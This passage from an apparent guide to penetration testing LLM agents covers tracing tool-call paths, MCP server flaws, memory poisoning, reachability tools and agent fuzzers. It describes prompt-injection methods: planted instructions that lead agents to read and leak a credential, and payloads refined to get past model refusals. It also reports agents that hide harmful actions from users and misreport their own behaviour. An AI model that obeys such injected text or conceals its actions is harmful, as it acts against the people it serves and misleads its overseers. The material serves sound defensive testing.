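The table's seven parts hold less information than their number suggests. Source, dependency and trust boundary have identical counts, which Cui treats as a single measurement, and the privilege column is empty. Beyond listing operations, the scan mainly shows whether a value from an agent-facing input seems to reach each one and whether something that looks like a guard is nearby. These are two of the things a tester records when tracing by hand, so the tool could save a lot of time. The run took 50.8 minutes on an ordinary business laptop.

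Cui found dependency evidence for 84.14% of file writes, 34.28% of command executions and 11.28% of calls to external tools. The higher figure for file writes doesn't mean they are more dangerous, because a file path often passes through a couple of visible lines, while a call to an external tool tends to go through framework code that the scan can't follow.

Cui then reproduced 22 selected behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was awaiting disclosure to the developers. In the other 20, the operation was real, but protections or the intended use meant that the behaviour didn't qualify as a vulnerability under the conditions tested. The 22 aren't a random sample, so one in 22 can't be used as a vulnerability rate for other agents.

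Whether an execution call is a vulnerability depends on who can influence the text that reaches it, what the guards do and what authority the call has. Pricing a test per execution call would reward the tester for counting calls instead of answering these questions. If a report lists several hundred calls as findings without this analysis, the client will spend weeks dismissing them. The count is also unstable. On the same five repositories, an earlier version of Cui's scanner found 531 candidates and a later version found 508.

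In a further study of nine cases, Cui listed five relevant facts about each, such as the operation and any guard. AgentSecGraph's record kept 41 of the 45 facts. A bare list of operations necessarily kept nine, one per case, because it contains nothing else. The result shows how much a bare list leaves out, but it doesn't measure how well AgentSecGraph detects vulnerabilities.

AgentSecGraph has considerable limits. Cui's single-author paper gives no miss rate for it because independent reviewers had not finished labelling the 344 operations meant to measure one. The tool parses Python code properly but traces mostly within single functions. For JavaScript and TypeScript it matches patterns in the text, which is weaker. Only seven of the 67 repositories are mainly TypeScript, so a client whose harness is in TypeScript should expect less from the tool.

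It also doesn't cover run-time permissions, so for the support agent it could not show what `ops-account` can do. Because the tracing is incomplete, a model may be able to reach many of the 58.85% of candidates without dependency evidence.

### What hides a path

In an agent, the path from model output to an execution call often includes a connection that isn't explicit in the client's code. *Decorators* commonly create such connections. A developer writes a label such as `@tool` above a function, and the framework adds the function to the list that the model sees. Nothing else in the program calls the function. A tester who traces the command back to the function's parameter will find no callers and may conclude that the code is dead. Testers can avoid this mistake by treating every parameter of a registered tool as model output.

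Frameworks also connect components through lists and settings. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand work over to a second agent, which can send email. In the code, the handover is one entry in a list of options, and so is the setting that requires approval for each email. The agents also share a stored session, so what one reads can influence the other. A web page could therefore plausibly influence an email, but an ordinary analysis of function calls shows no route from web search to email.

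Wang and colleagues' own tool, AgentFlow, has rules for five agent frameworks and draws these connections as a graph. They used it to find 238 risky routes from prompts to tools in 5,399 agent programs. The graph contains everything the program permits, since the code alone can't show which tool a model will choose, and this is what scoping needs. AgentFlow does not cover finished products such as Claude Code, or agents that people build without writing code.

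*Dispatch by name* makes it hard to see which function a tool call reaches. Many programs receive every tool call in one place and choose the function by comparing the tool's name, looking it up in a table, or assembling the function's name from text. Hou and colleagues read the code of 200 MCP servers, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. Of the 100 JavaScript and TypeScript servers, 44 used a single handler for every call. Of the 100 Python servers, 54 used decorators, but 32 followed a mixed or custom pattern, which no simple search would catch.

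The effect on standard tools is large. Hou and colleagues ran five analysers on 32 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities. CodeQL, a general-purpose analyser, found 1, Semgrep found 8, and Snyk Code found 10. MCPScan, which is made for MCP servers, found 11, although some of the cases were outside what it can analyse. Their own tool, MCP-BiFlow, links each tool name to its function before tracing, and found 30. They assembled the test set themselves, and it contains only vulnerable code, so it can't be used to measure false-alarm rates. Still, a clean scan from a general-purpose analyser is a weak reason for a client to skip the code review.

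*Dynamic registration* means that the program builds its list of tools while running, perhaps from a database, a folder of plugins or a server's reply. The source code then doesn't contain the list, but the tester can get it from the running system. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, wrote a small client that connected to 100 MCP servers and collected the names, descriptions and argument formats of 1,856 tools. A tester can quickly compare such a list with the tools found in the code to see whether any are missing. Shi and colleagues left out servers that generate their tool definitions at run time, so their study doesn't cover the hardest case.

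### Taint-style flaws in MCP servers

In a taint-style flaw, an untrusted value reaches an execution call without an adequate check, as in `restart_a`. Shi and colleagues collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers, and 43 were taint-style. Command injection, where the value becomes part of a command, accounted for 27. Forty of the 53 took effect when a model called a tool, and the other 13 when the server registered its tools.

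The model can't see these flaws because a tool's code stays on the server. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer inside a container. One of its tools writes a file to a given location. The tool pasted that location into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so someone who controlled the file's name could take over the container. Anyone reviewing the tool inventory would have listed this tool as a file write and missed the shell call.

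A path in a server with a published fix should stay in the trace because the fix may not work, though the tester can start at the fix. Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text, would fetch internal addresses on request. A developer added a check for private addresses, but a user later pointed out that it could be bypassed. Shi and colleagues examined 41 repaired vulnerabilities and found that four were still exploitable.

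Shi and colleagues propose adding security warnings to the tool descriptions and having the model reconsider each call before making it, without changing the server. On GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from 56.61% to 0.04%. The drop is impressive, but it was measured on a fixed set of prompts. The flawed code is still there and the protection relies on the model's own judgement, so a tester should record the defence and keep tracing.

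Large scans have confirmed few flaws relative to the number of repositories scanned. Hou and colleagues scanned 15,452 server repositories and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Many of the candidates they rejected resembled `restart_b` in that the user's input did not control where the request went. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Both counts are minimums, because they include only flaws that the tools flagged and the teams could confirm.

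Sun and colleagues' count also covers less than a client needs to know. They exclude tools meant to run commands because running a command is expected behavior for such a tool. That is reasonable, but an agent with an unrestricted shell tool would pass their scan. In a penetration test, that tool is likely to be the most important path in the system, since the customer who influences the model was never supposed to have shell access.

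The trace stops at a *remote MCP server* run by another company. The client's code shows a tool name and some arguments leaving over the network, but the client has never seen the source code that handles them. The model provider's servers may make the request instead of the harness. From the client's side, the tester can still establish which arguments the model controls, whether anything checks them before they leave, and what the access token sent with them permits. If the token can only read a calendar, the server's hidden code can't use it to do much more. The tester should record the consumer as unknown, and should not mark the path as safe just because the trace ended without reaching a command.

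## Which inputs can shape the model's output

Tracing the code shows where a tool call goes after the model writes it. An outsider can use the execution call at the end of that trace only if text they control can shape what the model writes. The source code shows much less about this earlier half of the path.

### Listing the input channels

Everything the model sees passes through the code that builds the prompt, so the tester starts there. The tester then traces each variable back to everyone who can write to it, since one input can have several authors. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides these inputs into the user's prompt, tool results, memory records, and text the agent generated itself.

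Suppose the support agent has since gained a search over the company's help pages, a long-term memory and a billing agent that it can consult. The tester's list might look like this:

| Input channel | Who can write to it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Developers who can edit the prompt | Whether the harness inserts anything variable, such as a customer's name |
| Ticket | Anyone who can file one | Subject, attachments and hidden text as well as the body |
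| Results of earlier tool calls, such as log lines | Anyone whose input the company's systems log | How long a result stays in the history |
| Help pages | Staff, and customers if the pages allow comments | Who approves an edit |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the MCP server | Whether the harness fetches them again after approval |
| Memory | Anyone who could write to another channel in an earlier session | What triggers a write |
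| Billing agent's replies | Anyone who can write to the billing agent's channels | Whether it reads customers' invoices or emails |

Some channels need an entry for each field. In the simulated email assistant of *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), the attacker controls the sender line, subject and body of the emails they send and can display someone else's name. They can't send mail from the user's account or alter a real contact's mail in transit. A guard that trusts the displayed name would therefore fail against this attacker, but one that acts only on mail from the user's own account should work.

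Siu and colleagues represent influence as a graph, in which an arrow from a user to a calendar means that the user has permission to access or influence it. For a penetration test, the graph also needs an arrow wherever somebody can influence a source without permission. For example, it needs an arrow from customers to the support agent's logs.

Tracing an agent's input back to its source can show that unexpected people are able to influence it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a phone's owner asks one agent to read a new text message. The message contains an instruction for a different agent, which manages the phone's settings, to remove an app, and the reading agent passes it on. Anyone who can text that phone can therefore add text to the settings agent's prompt, even though the settings agent never reads messages.

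Limiting the agent to logged-in staff isn't a good enough reason for a client to drop a channel from the test. OWASP's *Input threats* describes access control as a way to reduce the number of possible attackers, but it doesn't stop an indirect injection inside a permitted session, such as one in the supplier's email that the payroll manager asked the agent to summarise. Requiring the agent to log in to other services doesn't stop it either, because authentication "confirms identity, not intent".

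A lack of known incidents is also a poor reason to leave an input out of scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's 2026 list again ranks prompt injection first, although relatively few incidents are on record. The record can include only attacks that someone noticed and disclosed.

### What gets into memory

A chat message disappears from the prompt when the session ends, but a stored memory can come back months later, in a session with a different task. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways that text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

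- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- The operator's instructions tell the agent to save relevant information, and the model decides that the text qualifies.
- The prompt reaches its length limit or the session ends, and the model condenses the conversation into a stored summary.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure.

Only the first of these needs an explicit command, so a filter that looks for commands will miss planted text that resembles an ordinary fact. An attacker can also make a document long enough to trigger the summary while the planted text is still in the prompt. Once the text is in memory, current systems have no robust way to track where it came from, and the agent treats it as trusted knowledge. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and their attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average.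 They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in memory.

Other tests found higher success rates. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to plant false memories about the user, and succeeded up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5.

Stored text must still return to the prompt and influence the model. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately in *MemoryDojo*. They added an attacker's text to one tool result, then let an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks in fresh sessions. They tested five memory systems. For the results in the last column, another model refined the text over several rounds to suit the memory system.

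| Memory system | Runs in which the text was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks on which the attack worked | The same, with refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, it had saved the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left the text out. Finding planted text in the memory store therefore doesn't show that the text reaches the model.

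The amount already in memory matters too. Yang and colleagues also filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before planting refined text, and mixed several kinds of task. The attack then worked on none of Letta's later tasks. With Memora it worked on 5.32% of later tasks, but it worked at least once in 45.16% of runs. Testing an agent with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk in production, but an attack with a low success rate per task can still succeed eventually.

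### Reachability through a model call

Once text is in the prompt, the remaining question is whether it affects what the model writes. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write a model call as

`o = M(T[p1, …, pn])`

where `T` is the prompt template, each `p` is a value that the program inserts at run time, `M` is the model and `o` is its output. In the support agent, the inserted values are the ticket and the history. A value *reaches* the output if its content shows up there in some form. Copying counts, and so does a one-word decision that depends on the value.

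For third-party library code, an analyst can rely on a data-flow summary, a short statement of which inputs affect which outputs. Nobody can write one for a language model by reading its code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters. How much of an input reaches the output also depends on the prompt template. The same ticket may be copied word for word into one call's output and reduced to a priority score in another's.

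Without a summary, an analysis tool has to make a crude assumption about which inputs flow to the output. General-purpose analysers assume by default that none do, so they lose every path through the model. A tool that assumes they all do misses nothing, but it reports some inputs that the model ignored.

The second assumption is usually right. Xu and colleagues collected 8,119 pairs of an inserted value and an output from public Python applications, and in 93% of them the value reached the output. A later study, which introduced the tool Sightline, found that 12–14% of values did not.

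### PRISM

PRISM is Xu and colleagues' method for giving a finer answer. It classifies each value by how much of its content survives in the output. Applied to the support agent, the five levels look like this:

| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact words | The ticket names `mail-relay`, and so does the tool call |
| The meaning | "Nothing prints" becomes "the print service has failed" |
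| The main points | A long complaint becomes two sentences |
| One signal | The complaint becomes priority 4 |
| Nothing | The output shows no trace of the value |

An attacker may need to control only a single yes-or-no answer. If the model only approves or denies refunds, a customer who can change its answer controls whether the refund is paid.

PRISM also records the form of the output, which can be natural language, a structured format such as JSON, or something executable such as code or a shell command. Xu and colleagues derived 25 labels from these two dimensions and patterns they saw in the data. Three language models from different companies assign the labels, and a label stands if at least two agree. Four of the labels mean the value didn't reach the output, for instance because the model ignored it or refused the request.

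A vulnerability in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-22175, shows why the form of the model's output matters. An attacker sent the assistant a message containing a shell command that reads the system's password file. The attacker's content reached the output whether the model turned the message into a tool call or described the request in a sentence, but the harness ran the command only if the model made a tool call. Prose can still be harmful, for example in chat windows that load images automatically.

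Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on 353 pairs, each with an inserted value and an execution call, from 62 files. Reviewers judged that in 110 of the pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could influence the call. The comparison uses *precision*, the share of reported paths that are real, and *recall*, the share of real paths that the method reports. It also uses F1, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only when both are.

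| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every combination | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Best language model without the labels | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM found 103 of the 110 real paths and raised 39 false alarms, compared with 243 from reporting every combination. The labels can't account for much of this large improvement. PRISM uses them to discard values that don't reach the output, then has a language model trace the remaining outputs through the code to the execution call. "Ignored", the most common of the four discarding labels, applied to only 30 of the 353 combinations, and the paper lists none of the other three as occurring five times or more. Tracing the code must therefore have removed most of the false alarms. Xu and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative of assuming that every input reaches the output and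 then tracing the code, as a tester would by hand.

PRISM labels what happened to an ordinary value, but an attacker can choose a different one. Reviewers judged that four of the 30 values labeled "Ignored" could carry an attacker's influence to an execution call.

Whether a prompt injection works also depends on the model. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce OpenClaw's closed prompt-injection vulnerabilities on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only six still worked. They attribute the failure of the rest to the models' safety training. PRISM flagged all six in the old code and none after the fixes.

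### Sightline

*Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) examines the model's internals instead of comparing its input with its output. Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Information moves from one token's position to a later one only through attention, in which each position takes in a weighted mix of what came before it. If no later position puts any weight on an inserted value, a small change to that value can't alter the output. The paper's proof of this is computer-checked.

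In practice the model puts at least a little attention weight on everything, and weight alone doesn't show whether the output used a value. The model may put a lot of weight on a separator line and make no use of it. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns mean that the output used a value. It scores each value and reports those above a threshold.

Sightline sets the threshold by calibrating on repositories with known answers. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of these repositories, and the user will accept missing 1% of real flows. Sightline draws one real flow at random from each group and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, so at most nine of the 1,000 flows score below it. For a new program, the chance of missing a randomly drawn real flow is then at most 1%.

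This guarantee holds only if the new program resembles the calibration programs as closely as if it had been drawn at random from the same pool. It is also an average over many programs, so the miss rate for any one client's agent could be higher than 1%. Misses are more common where the model is most certain of its output. In a separate analysis with a 5% miss rate overall, Sightline missed 10.1% of the real flows in the most confident fifth of outputs. Short decisions, which could include the choice of a tool, often fall in that group.

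At the 1% setting, Sightline discarded 43.9–65.6% of the false flows, depending on which of four open models it examined. With a threshold from a different collection of programs, the range was 43.8–60.1%. Sightline takes 0.12–0.20 seconds per call on one graphics processor, whereas labeling a single value with a language model takes about 13 seconds and costs about four cents. Sightline also works for closed models, whose attention outsiders can't see, because an open model can process the same recorded prompt and output and give nearly the same answers.

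Like PRISM, Sightline analyzes a recorded call, and most of its test data used plausible values that a language model had filled in. This matters for security because, according to the paper's mathematics, a value's content partly determines how much attention it gets. A value can therefore get almost no attention in the recorded call and still change the output once someone rewrites it. Xu and colleagues constructed such a case, though no real flow in their data was nearly as weak.

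One test of Sightline used hostile text. It ran on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with injection attacks, with a harness that labels untrusted inputs and blocks any consequential tool call that carries the label. The harness blocks too much if every input passes on its label. With a new threshold set on these same tasks, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and let through none of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but 34 calls by one small open model are too few to justify dropping a channel from a penetration test.

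### What false alarms cost

For a single agent, assuming that every input can affect the model's output adds very little work. The support agent has seven input channels, so if 12–14% of inputs have no effect, the assumption is wrong for about one of them. The tester will find that out from a few trials on the running system.

Sightline could save testers more time on large systems. The newer programs in the Sightline study insert about 1.7 values per model call. At that rate, a company with 1,000 model calls in its code would have roughly 1,700 inserted values, of which 200 to 240 would not affect the output. Sightline would discard between 90 and 160 of those, saving two or three working days if a tester needs ten minutes to dismiss each one by hand. But at a 1% miss rate, it would also discard about 15 values that do affect the output, and the tester wouldn't know which.

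These tools are more useful for deciding what to test first. In PRISM's data, 52 of the 61 combinations in which the model wrote program code led to an execution call, compared with none of the 11 in which it wrote a general summary. A tester with two weeks and hundreds of model calls could start with the calls that write code or commands and end with the values marked as ignored.

Facts about the harness are a safer basis for excluding an input entirely, because the tester can confirm them in the code and they don't depend on how the model behaves that day. If only the client's developers can edit a value, an outsider can't use it. If the harness converts a value to a whole number before inserting it, the value can't contain an instruction, although a false number may still mislead the agent.

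## Confirming a path on the running system

The tester reads the code to list the paths that probably exist, then runs the agent to see which of them work. The two halves of a path need separate tests because a few runs are enough to check the downstream half, while the upstream half takes repeated trials.

### Sending a tool call without the model

OWASP advises testers to check tool calls independently of the model, by sending crafted calls straight to the layer that controls access to the tools. In the support agent, this means replacing one line of the harness:

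```
1  ticket = helpdesk.fetch(ticket_id)
2  output = '{"name": "restart_service", "arguments": "test-service"}'
3  call   = parse_tool_call(output)
```

Line 2 now supplies a tool call that the tester wrote, in place of the model's output. Everything after it runs as in production, including the name check on line 4. The client set up `test-service` as a dummy, and the support agent has no legitimate reason to restart it. If the service restarts, the arguments are unguarded, as the code trace suggested.

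The tester has to insert the call after the model and before the allowlist check on line 4. Calling `run_as` directly would skip that check, and the tester might then report a vulnerability that the allowlist prevents. Typing the request into a ticket would involve the model, and if the model refused, the tester wouldn't learn whether the harness would have stopped the call.

OWASP also recommends confirming that a control works under normal conditions before attacking it. For the support agent, the tester first sends a restart that the harness should allow. If that restart fails, perhaps because the test account has the wrong password, the failure of a forbidden restart is no evidence that the guard works.

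After that, the tester can try a tool that isn't on the list, a service outside the permitted range, another customer's account number, or a call with a missing field. Each test takes a run or two, unless the harness uses a second model to approve calls. That model can approve a call on one run and reject it on the next, so these tests need repeated trials.

If the harness rejects every service name except the print server's, no ticket can make this tool restart anything else. If the call goes through, only the model's behaviour prevents a customer's text from triggering the restart, and the client can start fixing the hole without waiting to learn how often an attack would succeed.

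The same approach works for searches. OWASP suggests querying the document index directly with different users' credentials. An index that returns payroll files to a warehouse supervisor fails the test even if the model's answer does not quote them.

### Following a marker along the whole path

In the second test, the tester starts as an outsider would, by filing a ticket that asks to restart a service with a made-up, random name. The tester then checks whether that name appears in the arguments that reach line 5. Nothing else in the system would produce the name, so if it appears, the call can be traced to the ticket. Using a new name for each run also shows which run caused which effect.

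The marker arrives only if the ticket's text enters the prompt, the model writes a tool call containing the marker, and the harness carries out the call. The tester should check each step separately. For agents that search documents, OWASP recommends putting the test document through the real ingestion process and confirming that a search returns it before testing whether the model acts on it. Otherwise, fifty runs without an effect may mean only that the search never found the document. OWASP also recommends sending test inputs through the system's production interface, so that any filters in front of the model are tested too.

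For a tool that reads data, the marker goes in the data it reads. In *Método Reprodutível para Avaliar a Resiliência de Agentes LLM*, a 2026 study from the University of Brasília, Silva, Messias and colleagues put a fake credential in a temporary home folder. They then asked agents to summarise a call for tenders whose annex contained planted instructions to find the credential and copy it into the summary. The planted text did not include the credential's value, so an agent could put it in the summary only by opening the file. The agents ran with no outside connection, so a leak could not go beyond the test machine.

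Testers need to remove their markers afterwards. OWASP advises checking that deleting a source document also removes it from the search index and any cache, and testers should run this check on any documents they planted.

### Invented output and hidden actions

A language model can write convincing output for a command that never ran. Abraham Kang, a security researcher at Grammarly, describes a case in Cyber Defense Magazine's *Fake (Hallucinated) Remote Code Execution (RCEs) in LLM Applications*. Someone reported that an assistant would run operating-system commands and sent a screenshot and a video as proof. When Kang's side tried the prompt, the output included warnings that the model couldn't execute anything. The reporter had removed the warnings beforehand by telling the model to show only idealised output.

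Kang checked by asking for a command that does nothing for 20 seconds. The reply came back in the usual five or six seconds, so the command had not run. Kang warns companies to run this check themselves, because a dishonest reporter can add a delay on the network. Kang also distrusts a ping as proof, since its source address can be forged, and recommends checking whether the code behind the prompt calls a function that executes anything. A tester can strengthen the timing check by trying several delays and seeing whether the reply time changes to match.

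Kang attributes such reports to fraud or inexperience. The possibility of inexperience is a good reason for a client to ask how a tester proved each finding. OpenAI's security bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, excludes cases where the model pretends to be a computer executing code. It also excludes code that runs inside the company's Python sandbox, since that is a product feature. Anyone who claims to have run code outside the sandbox must include the output of a command that identifies the operating system, which OpenAI can compare with the sandbox's known values. That comparison catches an honest mistake, but a model could invent the details of some other machine, so OpenAI's own logs are better evidence.

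The opposite error is to miss a harmful action because the reply doesn't mention it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read, then gave the user an ordinary summary of the inbox. The organisers checked what had happened without relying on the replies, and in 39 scenarios they used a program to compare the agent's actions with the target action.

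Silva and colleagues counted a leak when the fake credential appeared in the agent's reply. With Claude Opus 4.8 this happened in none of 300 runs, but the agent opened the credential file in 22 of them. For a penetration test, reading that file on a stranger's instructions is already an execution call that the stranger has influenced. A tester would therefore record a rate of about 7% from the tool trace, but 0% from the replies alone.

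Asking the agent what it did is also unreliable. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a trade site's test of consumer chatbots, used server logs because the assistants had misreported their own behaviour in two earlier tests.

Each kind of evidence has its own weakness:

| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reply | What the model wrote | The model may invent an action or leave one out |
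| The harness's tool trace | The model asked for the call | A later guard may have blocked it |
| A log on the system that received the call | The effect happened | Another run or user may have caused it, unless the marker is unique |
| A request arriving at the tester's own server | Something made an outbound connection | A link preview or the user's browser may have sent it |

A tester normally wants to see the marker in both the tool trace and a log on the receiving system. Text in the reply is good proof by itself only when it contains a secret the model could not have guessed, like the fake credential.

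### How many runs

If a marker reaches the call in 3 of 50 runs, the path exists and its reproduction rate is 6%. OWASP wants findings to include this rate because a single pass or fail means little when the system's answers can change from run to run.

A marker that never arrives is harder to interpret. Suppose that every run has the same chance *p* of showing the behaviour and that no run affects another. The chance that one run shows nothing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs in a row show nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

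```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

If the rate were any higher, a test of this size would have more than a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. This value of *p* is the 95% upper bound.

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

With 30 or more runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. An attack that works one time in four can still fail ten times in a row.

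By the same equation, a tester needs log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − *p*) runs, rounded up, to see a behaviour at least once with 95% confidence. That is 59 runs for a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs and 299 for one that occurs in 1%. In Silva and colleagues' experiment, a run with Opus 4.8 took about a minute on average, so 59 runs would take about an hour and 299 about five hours, one after the other. That is practical for the few paths that could do the most damage but probably not for all of them.

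A 1% success rate can still be serious. At that rate, someone who can file 100 tickets has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and filing tickets is free. OWASP warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because testers seldom saw it.

Repeated successes leave the true rate uncertain, just as repeated failures do. If five runs out of five succeed, the corresponding lower bound on the rate is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. That is just enough for the safety bounty programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, which accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. Such a threshold helps a company sort reports from strangers, but it would be a poor rule for a penetration test because it would reject an attack that works 1% of the time.

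### When the formula doesn't apply

The formula assumes independent runs with a constant rate. A tester can accidentally make the runs dependent. If the harness or the model provider returns a stored answer for a repeated prompt, 300 runs amount to one. Setting the model's randomness to zero has nearly the same effect. Runs that share a conversation or a memory influence each other, so each run should start from the same clean state. All runs should use the model version and settings that the client uses in production.

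Pooling runs from different attack texts is a subtler mistake. Silva and colleagues' 300 runs with Opus 4.8 covered ten texts, 30 runs each. They report an upper bound of 1.3%, using a somewhat more cautious formula than the one above. Three of the texts never gave workable directions to the file and failed on every model tested. Excluding them barely changes the bound, which is 1.4% by the simple formula for the remaining 210 runs. But each text had only 30 runs, which gives a bound of 9.5% for any single text. One of the other texts made a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, leak once in 30 runs. If that is its true rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have about a 70% chance of seeing no leak.

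The more serious problem is that a real attacker changes the text after a failure, and the rate changes with it. The bound covers only the texts the tester tried, on the agent as it was that week, not the best text somebody might write later. Silva and colleagues make this point about their own frozen texts. They add that Opus 4.8 had also written those texts, so the zero may partly reflect a blind spot in the attacker.

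Attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than published ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplace. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks and tried them on the rest, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. A tester who had used only the published attacks would have reported about one-seventh of that rate.

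CAISI also tried five attack goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Some attacks must therefore work nearly every time and others almost never, which the average does not show. A report should give a separate rate for each path and each goal.

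More recent models resist attacks far better. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the preceding conversation and knew the exact target action, advantages that most outsiders lack. But successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

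### AgentFuzz

Searching by hand for a text that works is slow. Fuzzing automates such searches for ordinary software by running a program on many inputs, altering the ones that get furthest, and trying again. Three research tools have adapted fuzzing to agents, and each addresses a different reason why a first attempt fails.

AgentFuzz, from *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025; a different team from LLMSmith's), looks for a message that will make an agent call a particular function. Like a tester reading code, it first lists the execution calls and traces each back through the functions that lead to it. The names of those functions usually describe what they do, so a language model can use them to write a plausible request. AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent and records which functions run. If the agent picks the wrong tool, a model rewrites the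 request. If the agent picks the right tool but a condition in the code blocks the value, a solver finds a value that would pass, and AgentFuzz puts it into the matching part of the request.

Once a request reaches the call, AgentFuzz adds a harmless payload, such as code that prints the number 1. Hooks (small pieces of monitoring code) on the execution calls then check whether the payload arrives, so the evidence comes from inside the program rather than from the agent's reply.

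AgentFuzz was tested on 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces. It examined 828 execution calls and reported 34 vulnerabilities, all real, in 14 of the agents. LLMSmith, which only reads code, reported 342 chains in the same 20 agents, of which ten were real. This difference is a strong reason to confirm the results of a code trace before reporting them.

A harmless payload getting through does not prove that a harmful one would, because the model may pass on the first and refuse the second. Liu and colleagues therefore exploited all 34 by hand. Fourteen required prompt injection to get past the model or its instructions, and five required bypassing restrictions on the code. A tester who stops at the harmless marker should say so in the finding, and the client and tester should agree beforehand how far beyond the marker the tester may go.

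AgentFuzz stops after five minutes per execution call and assumes that the attacker can talk to the agent directly. Liu and colleagues tested every agent with GPT-4o at its least random setting, so the results give little evidence of how often newer models would write the same calls. They also checked 83 of the calls AgentFuzz had passed as safe for missed vulnerabilities. In 78 the user couldn't control the value, and in four a strict check blocked it. The other was a real vulnerability, in which the agent stored the payload and ran it only after a second message in the same chat. Testers should therefore send a follow-up message before recording a failure.

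### ChainFuzzer

Many harmful results require several tools used in sequence. An agent looking for a software fix might search the web, download a file, save it and run it, and each step is reasonable for that task. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 open-source agents for such chains. Of the agents' 998 tools, 199 could pass an input to a dangerous function. ChainFuzzer worked backwards from these 199 to other tools whose results could feed them, and found 2,388 candidate chains.

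For each chain, a language model writes a request that leads the agent through the tools in order. If the agent departs from the chain, ChainFuzzer uses the log to find the step that went wrong and repairs the request. It accepts a request after five successful runs in a row. It then puts a payload into the user's message or into outside content that the agent reads, and changes the payload's form if the model blocks it.

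Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 needed more than one tool, so a test that checks tools one at a time would miss them. Outside content triggered 140 of the 365, and the user's own message triggered the other 225. For an agent that only trusted staff can talk to, the 140 triggered by outside content are more relevant.

In two measurements, revising the initial attempt greatly raised the success rate. On a sample of 200 chains with ten runs each, the first version of the request took the agent through the whole chain in 27.05% of runs, and the repaired version did so in 95.45%. Wu and colleagues then ran 500 trials of each payload strategy on 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities. The plain payload triggered the vulnerability in 18.20% of trials, compared with 88.60% for altered payloads.

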